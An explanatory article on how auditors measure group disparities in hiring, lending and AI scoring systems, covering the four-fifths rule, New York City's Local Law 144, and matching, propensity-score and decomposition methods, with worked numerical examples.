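The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages that group, if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). The benchmark is therefore whichever group has the highest selection rate in the data.

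EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* gives an example with hiring rates of 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indian applicants. Dividing the other three rates by the white rate, which is the highest, gives ratios of 85%, 80% and 75%, so the four-fifths rule flags only the American Indian rate. The document describes the rule as a practical way to direct enforcement agencies' attention, not a legal definition of discrimination.

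Because the four-fifths rule always uses the highest rate as the benchmark, chance differences between groups can make a fair procedure fail it. Suppose an employer has seven groups of 100 applicants, and every applicant has a 50% chance of selection. On average, the highest group rate will be near 57% and the lowest near 43%. Their ratio is about 0.76, which is below four-fifths even though the procedure favours no group. The Guidelines allow for this by warning against drawing conclusions from small numbers. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 75%. If one more Black applicant had been hired in place of a white one, Black applicants would have had the higher rate and become the benchmark, so the agencies would not infer adverse impact from these figures alone.

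The EEOC does not require employers to compare combined groups such as Black women. It reasons that neutral procedures with no adverse impact by race or by sex are unlikely to have an adverse impact on a combined group. That may often be true, but the example with four equal groups shows that it isn't mathematically guaranteed.

The Guidelines' future is in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. Two weeks later, the White House's regulatory office nonetheless renewed approval of their record-keeping requirements until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). OPM, the federal personnel agency, has removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC projected a final rescission in November,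 effective January 2027. In October the proposal to rescind them was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would remove the four-fifths benchmark from the EEOC's rules but would not end employers' liability for disparate impact. An employer defending a hiring tool would still need a comparison group, but would have less official guidance on which to use.

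### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), modelling them on the four-fifths rule but setting no pass mark. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor does the same with each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for all candidates.

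Unlike the Guidelines, the city requires separate ratios for combinations of sex and race. In one of DCWP's illustrations, a résumé screener's lowest ratio is 0.84 by race and 0.979 by sex, but 0.789 for Native American women. Only 17 of these women applied, however, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.9. Under the rule, auditors can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, as these women do.

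The 2% allowance doesn't always prevent a tiny group from setting the benchmark. In DCWP's other illustration, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Hispanic men and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the highest scoring rate, 75%. The second group has only four men, but they are 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor couldn't have excluded them. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the benchmark would have been 100% and everyone else's ratio would have dropped by about a quarter, with Hispanic men going from 1.00 to 0.75.

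Eightfold, which sells software that matches candidates to jobs, published the results of a recent, far larger audit in *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026). By race, Hispanic or Latino candidates had the highest scoring rate, 67.2%, and so became the benchmark. Black and white candidates both had a rate of 64.8%. When the audit grouped candidates by both race and sex, the benchmark was Hispanic or Latina women, at 70.5%. Relative to that benchmark, white men had a ratio of 0.882 and Asian women 0.880.

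With white men as the benchmark, Asian women would have had a ratio of almost 1, since the two groups' scoring rates were 62.1% and 62.2%. The city's method shows that both groups trailed Latinas by about 12%. It also avoids treating white people or men as the norm. But it can't show whether Latinas deserved their higher scores, because Eightfold reported no later outcomes and the rule didn't require any. The race comparison included about 15 million records and left out nearly 86 million for which the candidate's race was unknown.

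Researchers at Holistic AI, a company that sells AI-governance software, argue in *Local Law 144* that the scoring rate misses differences between groups away from the median. For example, two groups could each have half their members above the median while one group took every score in the top tenth. An employer who interviewed only the top tenth would then see candidates from just that group, even though the ratio of the two groups' scoring rates would be 1.

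The law still applies in 2026, but its effects are limited. A state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Employers don't have to act on the results of a bias audit, as JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains, although New York State has since written disparate impact into its human rights law. The city takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the federal government. EEOC (2026) has proposed abolishing the report, which could affect how auditors define the groups.

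### The control group in US fair lending

Fair-lending analysts usually specify the benchmark, often called the control group, rather than derive it from the data. CRA's *What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), a guide from an economics consultancy, uses non-Hispanic white applicants. If a credit model would approve 25% of them and 20% of Black applicants, the adverse impact ratio is 20 / 25 = 0.80. Some practitioners look more closely at ratios below 0.8 or 0.9, but regulators have set no threshold.

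Lenders learn whether approved borrowers repay, so analysts can check the predictions. CRA illustrates this with two groups sorted into ten bands by credit score. In every band, group 2 defaults more often than group 1, by 5 or 10 percentage points. If the lender predicts the same risk for everyone with the same score, it underestimates group 2's risk relative to group 1's. Group 2 could still have an approval ratio below 0.8, which would suggest that the model disadvantages group 2 even though the prediction errors would show that it understates that group's risk.

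The legal basis for these tests has narrowed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule on equal credit opportunity, effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the law. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws allow them for other loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

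### "Comparable situation" in EU law

EU equality law doesn't specify a benchmark group or a ratio. Žliobaitė summarises two directives from 2000, under which direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a hypothetical comparison, so a claimant doesn't have to find a real person who fared better. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage "compared with other persons". This wording is closest to a comparison with everyone outside the group.

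Both definitions concern treatment and disadvantage rather than prediction errors, though an error gap could be evidence of either. The test for direct discrimination also requires the people compared to be in a "comparable situation", meaning that they are alike in the ways that matter to the decision. The four-fifths calculation has no such requirement, so an American employer can work out an impact ratio from all applicants, whatever their qualifications.

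## How matching separates a group effect from a difference in composition

A raw error gap, like the four-fifths calculation, does not adjust for differences between the groups' members. One group may have many more of the cases on which the system errs most.

Suppose an insurer uses a system to predict how many days of work injured people will miss. The system over-predicts by 2 days for simple injuries and by 10 days for complex ones, whoever the person is. In the protected group 80% of the injuries are complex, perhaps because its members do more dangerous jobs. In the comparison group 20% are. The mean errors in days are:

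Protected group: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

Comparison group: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

The raw gap is 4.8 days, but people with the same kind of injury get the same error in both groups, so the matched error gap is zero. The whole raw gap is a composition effect, meaning it arises because the groups contain different mixes of cases.

Now suppose the system also adds 3 days to the prediction for every member of the protected group.

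| Injury | Mean error, protected group | Mean error, comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | +5 | +2 | 3 |
| Complex | +13 | +10 | 3 |
| All | +11.4 | +3.6 | 7.8 |

The matched gap is 3 days, the same amount the system added. An auditor who had only the bottom row would report a gap more than twice as large.

Composition can also hide a group effect. If the two groups swapped their mixes of injuries, the protected group's mean error would be 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.6 and the comparison group's would be 8.4. The raw gap would be −1.8, which looks like leniency toward the protected group, although the system would still add 3 days for every protected member.

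*Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ch'ng and Chua, 2026) compared demographic groups' prediction errors with the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group's values tend to be higher than another's. The paper's basic model passed 15 of 19 tests. The test doesn't adjust for differences in composition, so the four failures could mean either that the model scores some groups differently or that those groups wrote more of the essays it tends to misjudge.

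Pfohl, Harris and colleagues show that even the best possible model, tested on representative data, will generally perform differently across groups whose cases differ (*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, 2025).

### Splitting the raw gap in two

The same arithmetic works for any number of case types, which statisticians call strata. For stratum *k*, let *w*₁ₖ be the share of the protected group that falls in it and *m*₁ₖ the protected group's mean error there. Let *w*₀ₖ and *m*₀ₖ be the same quantities for the comparison group. The raw gap is then:

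*g* = Σ *w*₁ₖ (*m*₁ₖ − *m*₀ₖ) + Σ (*w*₁ₖ − *w*₀ₖ) *m*₀ₖ

The first sum is the matched error gap, an average of the gaps within the strata. The second is the composition effect, the difference that would remain if the system made the comparison group's errors for everybody. (Multiplying out the brackets confirms the formula, because the terms *w*₁ₖ*m*₀ₖ cancel.) In the example, the first sum is 3 and the second is 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 4.8.

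This version weights each stratum's gap by the protected group's mix of cases. An equally correct version uses the comparison group's mix for the matched gap and the protected group's errors for the composition effect. The two versions give the same results when the gap is the same in every stratum, but otherwise they can differ a lot.

Suppose that predictions for protected members are 2 days higher than for others with complex injuries, and 3 days lower than for others with simple ones. The raw gap is 5.8 days, and the weights given to the two kinds of injury determine how much of it is attributed to a group effect and how much to a difference in composition.

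| Mix of cases used as weights | Matched error gap | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group's (80% complex) | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Comparison group's (20% complex) | −2.0 | +7.8 |
| Average of the two (50% complex) | −0.5 | +6.3 |

The third row corresponds to the unexplained difference, a measure Žliobaitė describes for decisions such as loan approvals. A drawback is that neither group has that mix.

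Auditors usually want to know how the system treats the protected group's actual members compared with other people in the same position. Weighting the strata by the protected group's own mix measures this, so it is the natural default. Weighting by the comparison group's mix is more hypothetical, because it estimates how that group's errors would change if the system treated its members like the protected group. An auditor should choose both the comparison group and the weights in advance, and publish the gap in each stratum. Here the separate gaps of +2 and −3 are more informative than any average of them.

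### Sorting people into strata

The simplest way to match is to do what the example did:

1. Choose the matching variables and their categories before looking at any errors.
2. Sort the members of both groups into strata, so that everyone in a stratum has the same categories.
3. In each stratum, subtract the comparison group's mean error from the protected group's.
4. Average these gaps, weighting each by the share of the protected group in that stratum.

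The result is easy to explain and check, and it requires no assumptions about how errors vary across strata. But the number of strata grows quickly with the number of variables. Five variables with four categories each give 4⁵ = 1,024 strata, and in a dataset of a few thousand people many of these will contain only one group or nobody. Broader categories put more people in each stratum, but those people are less alike. Whether it is legitimate to match on a given variable is a separate question.

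### Finding each person's nearest neighbour

An auditor can pair each protected member with the most similar member of the comparison group instead of using categories. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) applies this method to pay, matching each woman to the man closest to her on the other characteristics and using his salary as an estimate of what she would have earned as a man. In an audit of errors, the auditor uses the matched person's error to estimate the error the protected member would have had as a member of the comparison group.

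Suppose the insurer records the severity of each injury on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Protected member's severity | Error | Nearest comparison member's severity | Error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +9 | 72 | +8 | +1 |
| 60 | +8 | 55 | +6 | +2 |
| 30 | +4 | 31 | +4 | 0 |

The matched gap is the average difference, 1 day. The comparison group has a fourth member, with a severity of 10 and an error of +1, who is nobody's nearest neighbour and so is left out of the matched comparison. The raw gap includes that person and is 7 − 4.75 = 2.25 days, so more than half of it comes from the difference in severity.

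To match people on several characteristics, auditors need a rule for combining the differences into one distance. A difference of ten years in age should not count the same as a difference of ten dollars in income, so auditors normally put the variables on a common scale first. They also have to decide whether one member of the comparison group can be matched to several people, and set a limit, called a caliper, on how far apart two matched people can be.

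After matching, the auditor checks that the two groups resemble each other. In *Evaluating Gender Wage Inequality in Academia using Causal Inference Methods* (2025), the average length of women's and men's careers differed by 0.29 standard deviations before matching and 0.04 afterwards. A pay gap of about 6% remained.

If the groups still differ too much after matching, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* recommends matching again until the match is acceptable. This is safe as long as the auditor judges the match only by how similar the groups' characteristics are, because someone who could see the prediction errors could keep rematching until the gap in average error disappeared.

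### Propensity scores

People who match closely on many characteristics are hard to find. A propensity score replaces those characteristics with one number, the probability that a person who has them belongs to the protected group. The term comes from medical research, where it means the probability that a patient receives a treatment.

The auditor first fits a model, often a logistic regression, that predicts group membership from the matching variables, without using the errors. The auditor then compares the errors of people with similar scores from this model. Two people with the same score may differ on any one characteristic, but if the model is right, protected and comparison members with that score have the same mix of characteristics on average.

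Auditors can pair people with similar scores or sort them into strata. Žliobaitė reports that Calders and colleagues split the scores into five ranges and measured discrimination separately in each, without combining the five results.

A third option is to keep everyone and change how much each person counts. A comparison member whose propensity score is *e* gets the weight *e* / (1 − *e*), which gives more influence to people who resemble the protected group. If the two groups of injured workers are the same size, 80% of the people with complex injuries belong to the protected group. A comparison member with a complex injury therefore has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and one with a simple injury has a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Among ten comparison members, two have complex injuries and eight have simple ones, so their weighted mean error is:

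(2 × 4 × 10 + 8 × 0.25 × 2) / (2 × 4 + 8 × 0.25) = 84 / 10 = 8.4

This equals the protected group's mean error in the version of the example with no group effect, so the weighted gap there is zero, as it should be.

*Estimating Racial Disparities in Emergency General Surgery* (2022) used weights for a similar purpose, as *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* explains. The researchers reweighted white patients' records to resemble Black patients' and compared the two groups' outcomes after surgery. Also adjusting for the treating hospital made the disparity substantially smaller.

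Pfohl and colleagues compare a model's performance in one group with its performance in the whole population, reweighted to have that group's mix of cases. They tried this on US census data with two models, one predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 and the other predicting whether a person has public health insurance. Differences in recorded characteristics explained more of the racial differences in performance for the income model than for the insurance model, where most of the differences remained after reweighting.

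They also warn that, with any method of matching, a badly fitted model can pass a matched comparison as easily as an excellent one, provided that it ignores group membership and people with the same characteristics have the same average outcomes in both groups. Suppose the insurer's system is poor at complex injuries because its developers had few records from dangerous jobs. The matched gap is zero, but the protected group still bears most of the resulting errors.

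### Regressing the error on group and case type

Regression can adjust for many characteristics at once without sorting or pairing anybody. The auditor treats each person's error as the outcome and fits an equation such as:

error = *a* + *b* × protected + *c* × complex

Here "protected" is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else, and "complex" is 1 for complex injuries and 0 for simple ones. For the system that adds 3 days, least squares gives *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 8, where *b* is the matched gap.

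This works because the gap is the same for both kinds of injury. In the version with gaps of +2 and −3, a single coefficient has to summarize both gaps. Least squares gives the most weight to strata where both groups are well represented. With groups of equal size, the two strata get equal weight, so *b* is −0.5, even though 80% of protected members have injuries for which the gap is +2.

Ulrick, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, makes this criticism of many published studies. If a characteristic has a different effect in each group, the coefficient on group membership in a pooled regression is a biased measure of the disparity. Ulrick recommends fitting a separate regression for each group. An auditor can get the same information from one equation by adding the product of "protected" and "complex" as a term.

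In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) used regression to audit the errors of their own company's product, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or send the request to a human reviewer. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. The cases fell under 27 medical guidelines with different error rates. Because women and men need different treatments, a difference in which guidelines applied to them could have looked like a sex difference in error rates.

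The system disagreed with the nurses in 5.8% of women's cases and 6.3% of men's, a raw difference of half a percentage point. After the researchers adjusted for the guideline and one other characteristic at a time, the difference was between 0.2 and 0.5 points. The adjusted estimates for race were also close to zero, but only 920 records mentioned race. Those estimates were uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, so the audit can't rule out a sizeable racial difference.

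The audit also counts a wrong approval and an unnecessary referral both as one error, so it measures accuracy and not direction.

### Older forms of the same idea

Social scientists developed most of these methods decades ago, largely to study pay. The Peters-Belson method fits a regression to one group and uses it to predict what members of the other would have received. *Using the Peters--Belson method to measure health care disparities* (2005) describes this as estimating the values for minority members "had they been members of the majority group".

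To apply this method to prediction errors, an auditor first fits a regression of the error on the matching variables, using only the comparison group. For the injured workers, this gives error = 2 + 8 × complex. The auditor then uses that equation to predict an error for every protected member, which gives an average of 2 + 8 × 0.8 = 8.4 days. Subtracting this average from the protected group's actual mean error of 11.4 days leaves the matched gap of 3 days.

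The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, named after a demographer and two economists, fits a regression to each group. Write the protected group's equation as *a*₁ + *b*₁*x* and the comparison group's as *a*₀ + *b*₀*x*, where *x* is a matching variable with averages *x̄*₁ and *x̄*₀. A least-squares line with a constant passes through the averages, so *m*₁ = *a*₁ + *b*₁*x̄*₁ and *m*₀ = *a*₀ + *b*₀*x̄*₀. Subtracting one from the other, then adding and subtracting *b*₀*x̄*₁, gives:

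*g* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₀) *b*₀ + [(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (*b*₁ − *b*₀) *x̄*₁]

The first term is the composition effect, which economists call the explained part. For the injured workers, it is (0.8 − 0.2) × 8 = 4.8. The expression in brackets is the unexplained part, here 5 − 2 = 3, and it always equals the Peters-Belson result. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that the explained part closely corresponds to the composition effect from the stratum formula if the regressions include an indicator for every stratum.

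In a regression, using *b*₁ instead of *b*₀ in the first term corresponds to switching to the other group's mix of cases. Economists have also proposed compromises between the two. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists the average of the two groups' coefficients, an average weighted by group size, and the coefficients from a regression on both groups together.

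Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested whether the choice of reference group changes the conclusions. They split the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care into explained and unexplained parts, for each of 139 overlapping selections of patients. With linear regression, switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 of the 139 selections. With TabPFN, a much more flexible machine-learning model, it did so in 76. Most of these reversals were not statistically significant at the 5% level, but 2 of the linear ones and 19 of the TabPFN ones were.

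In one selection of patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Men's worse condition on admission accounted for 2.1 of those points when women were the reference group. With men as the reference group, their condition appeared slightly protective, accounting for −0.7 points, though that figure was not distinguishable from zero.

Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions and not averaging them, because the average of a positive and a negative figure hides the disagreement. They see no general reason to prefer one version. Auditors usually do have a reason to prefer one, because their question concerns the protected group's members. Even then, a result that changes sign under the other version needs an explanation, because it means the system treats the protected group worse in some kinds of case and better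 in others.

### Cases with no counterpart

No method can match people who have no counterpart in the other group. Suppose the protected group's injuries are 20% simple, 50% complex and 30% very complex, and nobody in the comparison group has a very complex injury. The matched gap is 3 days for simple and complex injuries. The system over-predicts by 25 days for very complex injuries, but we can't tell from the data how much it would over-predict for comparison members with the same injuries.

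Regression gives an answer anyway, by extending the pattern beyond the data. The comparison group's errors rise from 2 days for simple injuries to 10 for complex ones, so a straight line predicts 18 for very complex ones. That makes the gap 25 − 18 = 7 days for very complex injuries and 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 days overall. But the errors may rise faster than a straight line. If comparison members with very complex injuries would also have had an error of 25 days, the overall gap would be only 2.1 days. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

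*Estimating Racial Disparities in Emergency General Surgery* analyses this risk for the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder method. The method's estimates become less precise as the groups' characteristics differ more. More data reduces the random error, but not the error from assuming a straight line where the true relationship is curved.

It is more honest to report the gap for the people who can be matched and say how many can't. Here that would be a gap of 3 days for 70% of the protected group and no estimate for the rest. The economist Hugo Ñopo built this into a method for pay gaps in 2008, which *Detailed Gender Wage Gap Decompositions* (2024) uses. The method splits the pay gap between matched women and men into explained and unexplained parts, then adds separate terms for how the unmatched women and the unmatched men differ from the matched members of their own sex.

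When the categories are narrow, many of them can lack overlap between groups. *An Approach to Gender Pay Equity Analysis Using Bayesian Hierarchical Regression* (2020) compared workers in the same job and location. More than 68% of these job-location groups contained only one gender, and almost 41% contained a single worker. The share of workers without a counterpart of the other gender was presumably much lower than 68%, since the largest group had 826 people.

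Weighting can conceal how few comparison members resemble the group. If a comparison member has a propensity score of 0.99, their weight is 99, and one person's error can dominate the average. Pfohl and colleagues show that in the extreme case, where people's characteristics almost identify their group, controlling for those characteristics explains any difference in performance, whatever its cause. Their method then puts nearly all the weight on the group's own members, so it compares the group with itself.

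### German and Japanese writers' TOEFL essays

Gayed's test of Google's Gemma 3 on 12,100 TOEFL essays shows what matching can reveal and what it can miss. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band, and the mix of bands varied widely across the writers' 11 first languages. The raters placed 61.2% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 1.4% in the low band, compared with 17.1% and 21.2% of the Japanese speakers' essays.

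An audit of overall accuracy would have found little difference between the groups. How often the model put essays in the same band as the human raters ranged from 75.6% for Italian speakers to 79.8% for Turkish speakers, with German speakers at 76.5% and Japanese speakers at 79.1%. The results within each band were very different from these overall figures.

| Human band | German speakers' essays | Agreement | Japanese speakers' essays | Agreement |
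|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 20.0% | 233 | 63.9% |
| Medium | 412 | 63.6% | 679 | 91.9% |
| High | 673 | 85.6% | 188 | 51.6% |

The model was much more accurate for Japanese speakers in the lower two bands and for German speakers in the high band. Each group's overall figure looks fairly good because most of its essays were in the bands where the model did well for that group.

The choice of weights decides which group the model appears to serve better. With the German speakers' mix of bands, agreement would be 76.5% for German speakers and 66.9% for Japanese speakers. With the Japanese speakers' mix, it would be 58.1% and 79.1%. (The low-band figure for German speakers rests on 15 essays, but they make little difference to the comparison.)

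Gayed attributes the pattern to the model's tendency to score European-language speakers above East Asian-language speakers in the same band. Higher scores make the model more likely to place a low essay in the medium band by mistake and to place a high essay correctly. Among essays that human raters had placed in the low band, the model's band matched theirs for 66.0% of the 500 by East Asian-language speakers and 48.3% of the 321 by European-language speakers. Of the 166 essays by European-language speakers that did not match, the model placed 164 in the medium band and 2 in the high band.

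The ranking of the 11 languages was also similar in every band, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.96. German speakers' scores were furthest above their band's average, by 0.55 standard deviations, and Japanese and Korean speakers' scores were furthest below it, by 0.34.

These are differences in the model's predictions, not in its errors. But the gap in average error between two groups equals the gap in their average predictions minus the gap in their average outcomes, so if the groups have the same average outcome, the error gap equals the prediction gap.

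Comparing essays within a band is meant to hold the outcome equal. If it did, the score differences between European-language and East Asian-language speakers, which ranged from 0.21 points for low essays to 0.33 for medium ones, are also error gaps. These gaps are similar enough that the matched gap is about 0.31 points with either group's mix of bands as weights.

Matching by band is imperfect because essays in the same band can still differ in quality. If European-language speakers' high-band essays averaged 4.5 and East Asian-language speakers' averaged 4.2, even a perfectly accurate model would show a gap of 0.3 points.

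A difference in this direction is likely, because a group with more essays in the high band will probably also have more of them near the top of that band. For a rough estimate, suppose each regional group's exact human scores follow a bell curve that fits its shares of low, medium and high essays. The European-language essays would then score about 0.1 points higher on average in the medium and high bands, and almost no higher in the low band. That difference would account for less than half of the gap in any band.

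The estimate assumes a bell curve, which the public data can't confirm, and random error in the human ratings could also add to the gap. Still, the estimate suggests that the coarse bands explain only some of the difference. Gayed notes that the exact human scores, or a second rating of a sample of the essays, could settle the question. With exact scores, an auditor could make separate comparisons among essays rated 4 and among essays rated 5.

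## Which characteristics should be held equal

Gayed compared essays that human raters had placed in the same band, and so matched on the recorded outcome. The insurer's auditor matched on the type of injury, which is one of the inputs to the prediction. An auditor can also compare people who received the same prediction. These three kinds of matching test different things and can give different results on the same data.

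### Inputs, predictions and outcomes

Since an error gap is the gap in average predictions minus the gap in average outcomes, each kind of matching makes one of those two parts zero. (For inputs, meaning the facts a system uses, this holds only if the system ignores group membership.)

| Held equal | What is left of the gap | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Difference in outcomes | Do people with the same recorded facts turn out differently in the two groups? |
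| Prediction | Difference in outcomes | Does the same prediction mean the same thing in both groups? |
| Recorded outcome | Difference in predictions | Do people who turn out alike get different predictions? |

Suppose a system predicts exam marks only from whether the student passed a mock exam. Students in the real exam get either 80 or 40. In both groups, three quarters of those who passed the mock get 80, as do one quarter of those who failed it. The system predicts 70 for a pass and 50 for a fail, and both predictions are right on average. In the comparison group 80% of students passed the mock, and in the protected group 20% did.

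The gap is zero when students are matched on the input or on the prediction, but not when they are matched on the outcome. Among students who went on to get 80, the average prediction is 68.5 in the comparison group and 58.6 in the protected group, a gap of −9.9 marks. The gap among students who got 40 is also −9.9.

A student in the protected group who got 80 could fairly complain that the system expected less of her than of equally successful students in the other group. But nobody who had only the mock results could have made better predictions for either group. Matching on the outcome therefore mixes bias with ordinary uncertainty about the future. It suits essay scoring better than forecasting, because an essay's quality is already fixed when the system scores it, though random error in the human scores still produces a smaller version of the same effect.

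Matching on inputs and matching on predictions can also give different results, because people with different inputs can get the same prediction. Say the insurer's system predicts 20 days off work both for young workers with severe injuries, who miss 24, and for older workers with mild ones, who miss 16. If the young workers make up 75% of the protected members with this prediction and 25% of the comparison members with it, the two groups miss an average of 22 and 18 days. The gap at the same prediction is −4 days, although it is zero within each kind of worker. The system weighs age and severity wrongly, and only matching on predictions shows that this mistake affects the groups unequally.

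### Systems that ignore group membership

Suppose a system has no access to group membership, and an auditor compares people who match exactly on every input. Write *x* for the inputs and *f*(*x*) for the prediction. Two people with the same *x* get the same *f*(*x*), whichever group they belong to. If *y*₁(*x*) and *y*₀(*x*) are the groups' average outcomes at those inputs, the gap is:

[*f*(*x*) − *y*₁(*x*)] − [*f*(*x*) − *y*₀(*x*)] = *y*₀(*x*) − *y*₁(*x*)

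The prediction cancels out. If the insurer swapped its system for one that predicted 1,000 days off work for everybody, the matched gap would not change at all. So this gap can't be evidence that the system treats the groups differently. It means that people with the same inputs have different outcomes on average, and therefore that group membership goes together with something that the inputs leave out. (The records might also measure the outcome differently in the two groups.)

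Mortgage data contain a gap of this kind. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, studied about two million US applications from 2018. Among applicants whose debts were very high relative to their income, lenders turned down 75% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 80% of others. A model given only this information about their debts would predict the same chance of refusal for all of them, so its error would be five percentage points higher for Hispanic or Latino applicants. Tenev suggests that such differences can arise if highly indebted applicants from one group tend to have steadier jobs, which lenders see but the public data omit.

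A zero gap doesn't show that the system is unbiased either. Tenev added simulated bias against Hispanic and Latino applicants to the real decisions, then trained a machine-learning model on the altered data without including ethnicity as an input. The model reproduced the bias because other variables carried enough information about ethnicity. Two applicants with identical inputs would still have received identical predictions. An auditor who matched applicants on every input would have held equal the variables that carried the bias.

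The cancellation is exact only when the matching is exact. A language model that scores essays uses the whole text, and no two students write the same essay. An auditor can match on topic or length, but matched students will still get different predictions, and part of the gap may come from how their wording affects the model's output.

### Two opposite mistakes

An auditor who leaves out a relevant characteristic can find a group effect that isn't there. The raw gap of 4.8 days for injured workers, for example, came entirely from the mix of injuries. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. It is hard to avoid completely, because no dataset records everything that matters.

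The opposite mistake is to hold equal a characteristic that is part of how the discrimination happens or is a proxy for the group. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the extreme example of controlling for the pitch of people's voices in a test for sex discrimination. Postcodes are less clear-cut, because in a segregated city they are a proxy for race but may also give a lender legitimate information.

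Ayres illustrated the problem with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court established disparate impact. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, a rule that shut out most Black employees and had little to do with the work. A regression that controlled for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial disparity. But the diploma rule was the practice being challenged, so controlling for diplomas would have hidden the harm it caused.

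The same thing can happen in an audit of errors. Suppose 10% of borrowers default in both groups and in every part of a city. A lender's system nevertheless predicts a 15% risk for anyone in the northern district and 10% for everyone else. In the protected group 80% of borrowers live in the north, and in the comparison group 20% do. The mean errors, in percentage points, are:

| District | Protected group | Comparison group | Gap |
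|---|---|---|---|
| North | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | +4 | +1 | 3 |

The system overstates the protected group's risk by three points more than the comparison group's because it relies on address, which has no bearing on default. An auditor who matches people on district will report no gap.

The arithmetic is the same as for the injured workers, whose raw gap also vanished after matching, but the matching variable is different. Complex injuries keep people off work longer, so any sensible system has to distinguish them from simple ones. Being in the northern district doesn't help predict default, though it is a good predictor of group membership. No formula for splitting the gap can detect this difference, so the auditor has to justify each matching variable separately and should publish the raw gap beside the matched one.

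### Matching on expected outcomes

As a compromise, Ayres proposed including a suspect variable in the regression but capping its coefficient at a level the auditor can justify. Jung and colleagues object that such a cap is hard to choose and defend.

Their alternative, risk-adjusted regression, lets each characteristic count only as far as it predicts the outcome. It was designed for decisions, such as whether to search someone, and has three steps:

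1. Estimate each person's risk from everything on record, including group membership.
2. Compare how often the two groups get the decision among people with the same estimated risk.
3. Work out how much the result would change if the decision-makers had acted on something the data don't record.

Jung and colleagues tried this on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to those for white pedestrians.

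| Held equal | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything on record before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything removed most of the disparity, but the controls included officers' notes of "furtive movements", which were correlated with race and poorly predicted who had a weapon. Controlling for risk alone made the disparity larger than the raw disparity, because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed than the Black and Hispanic people they stopped (2.7%, against 1.5% and 1.7%). Officers still frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often after the researchers allowed for an unmeasured factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

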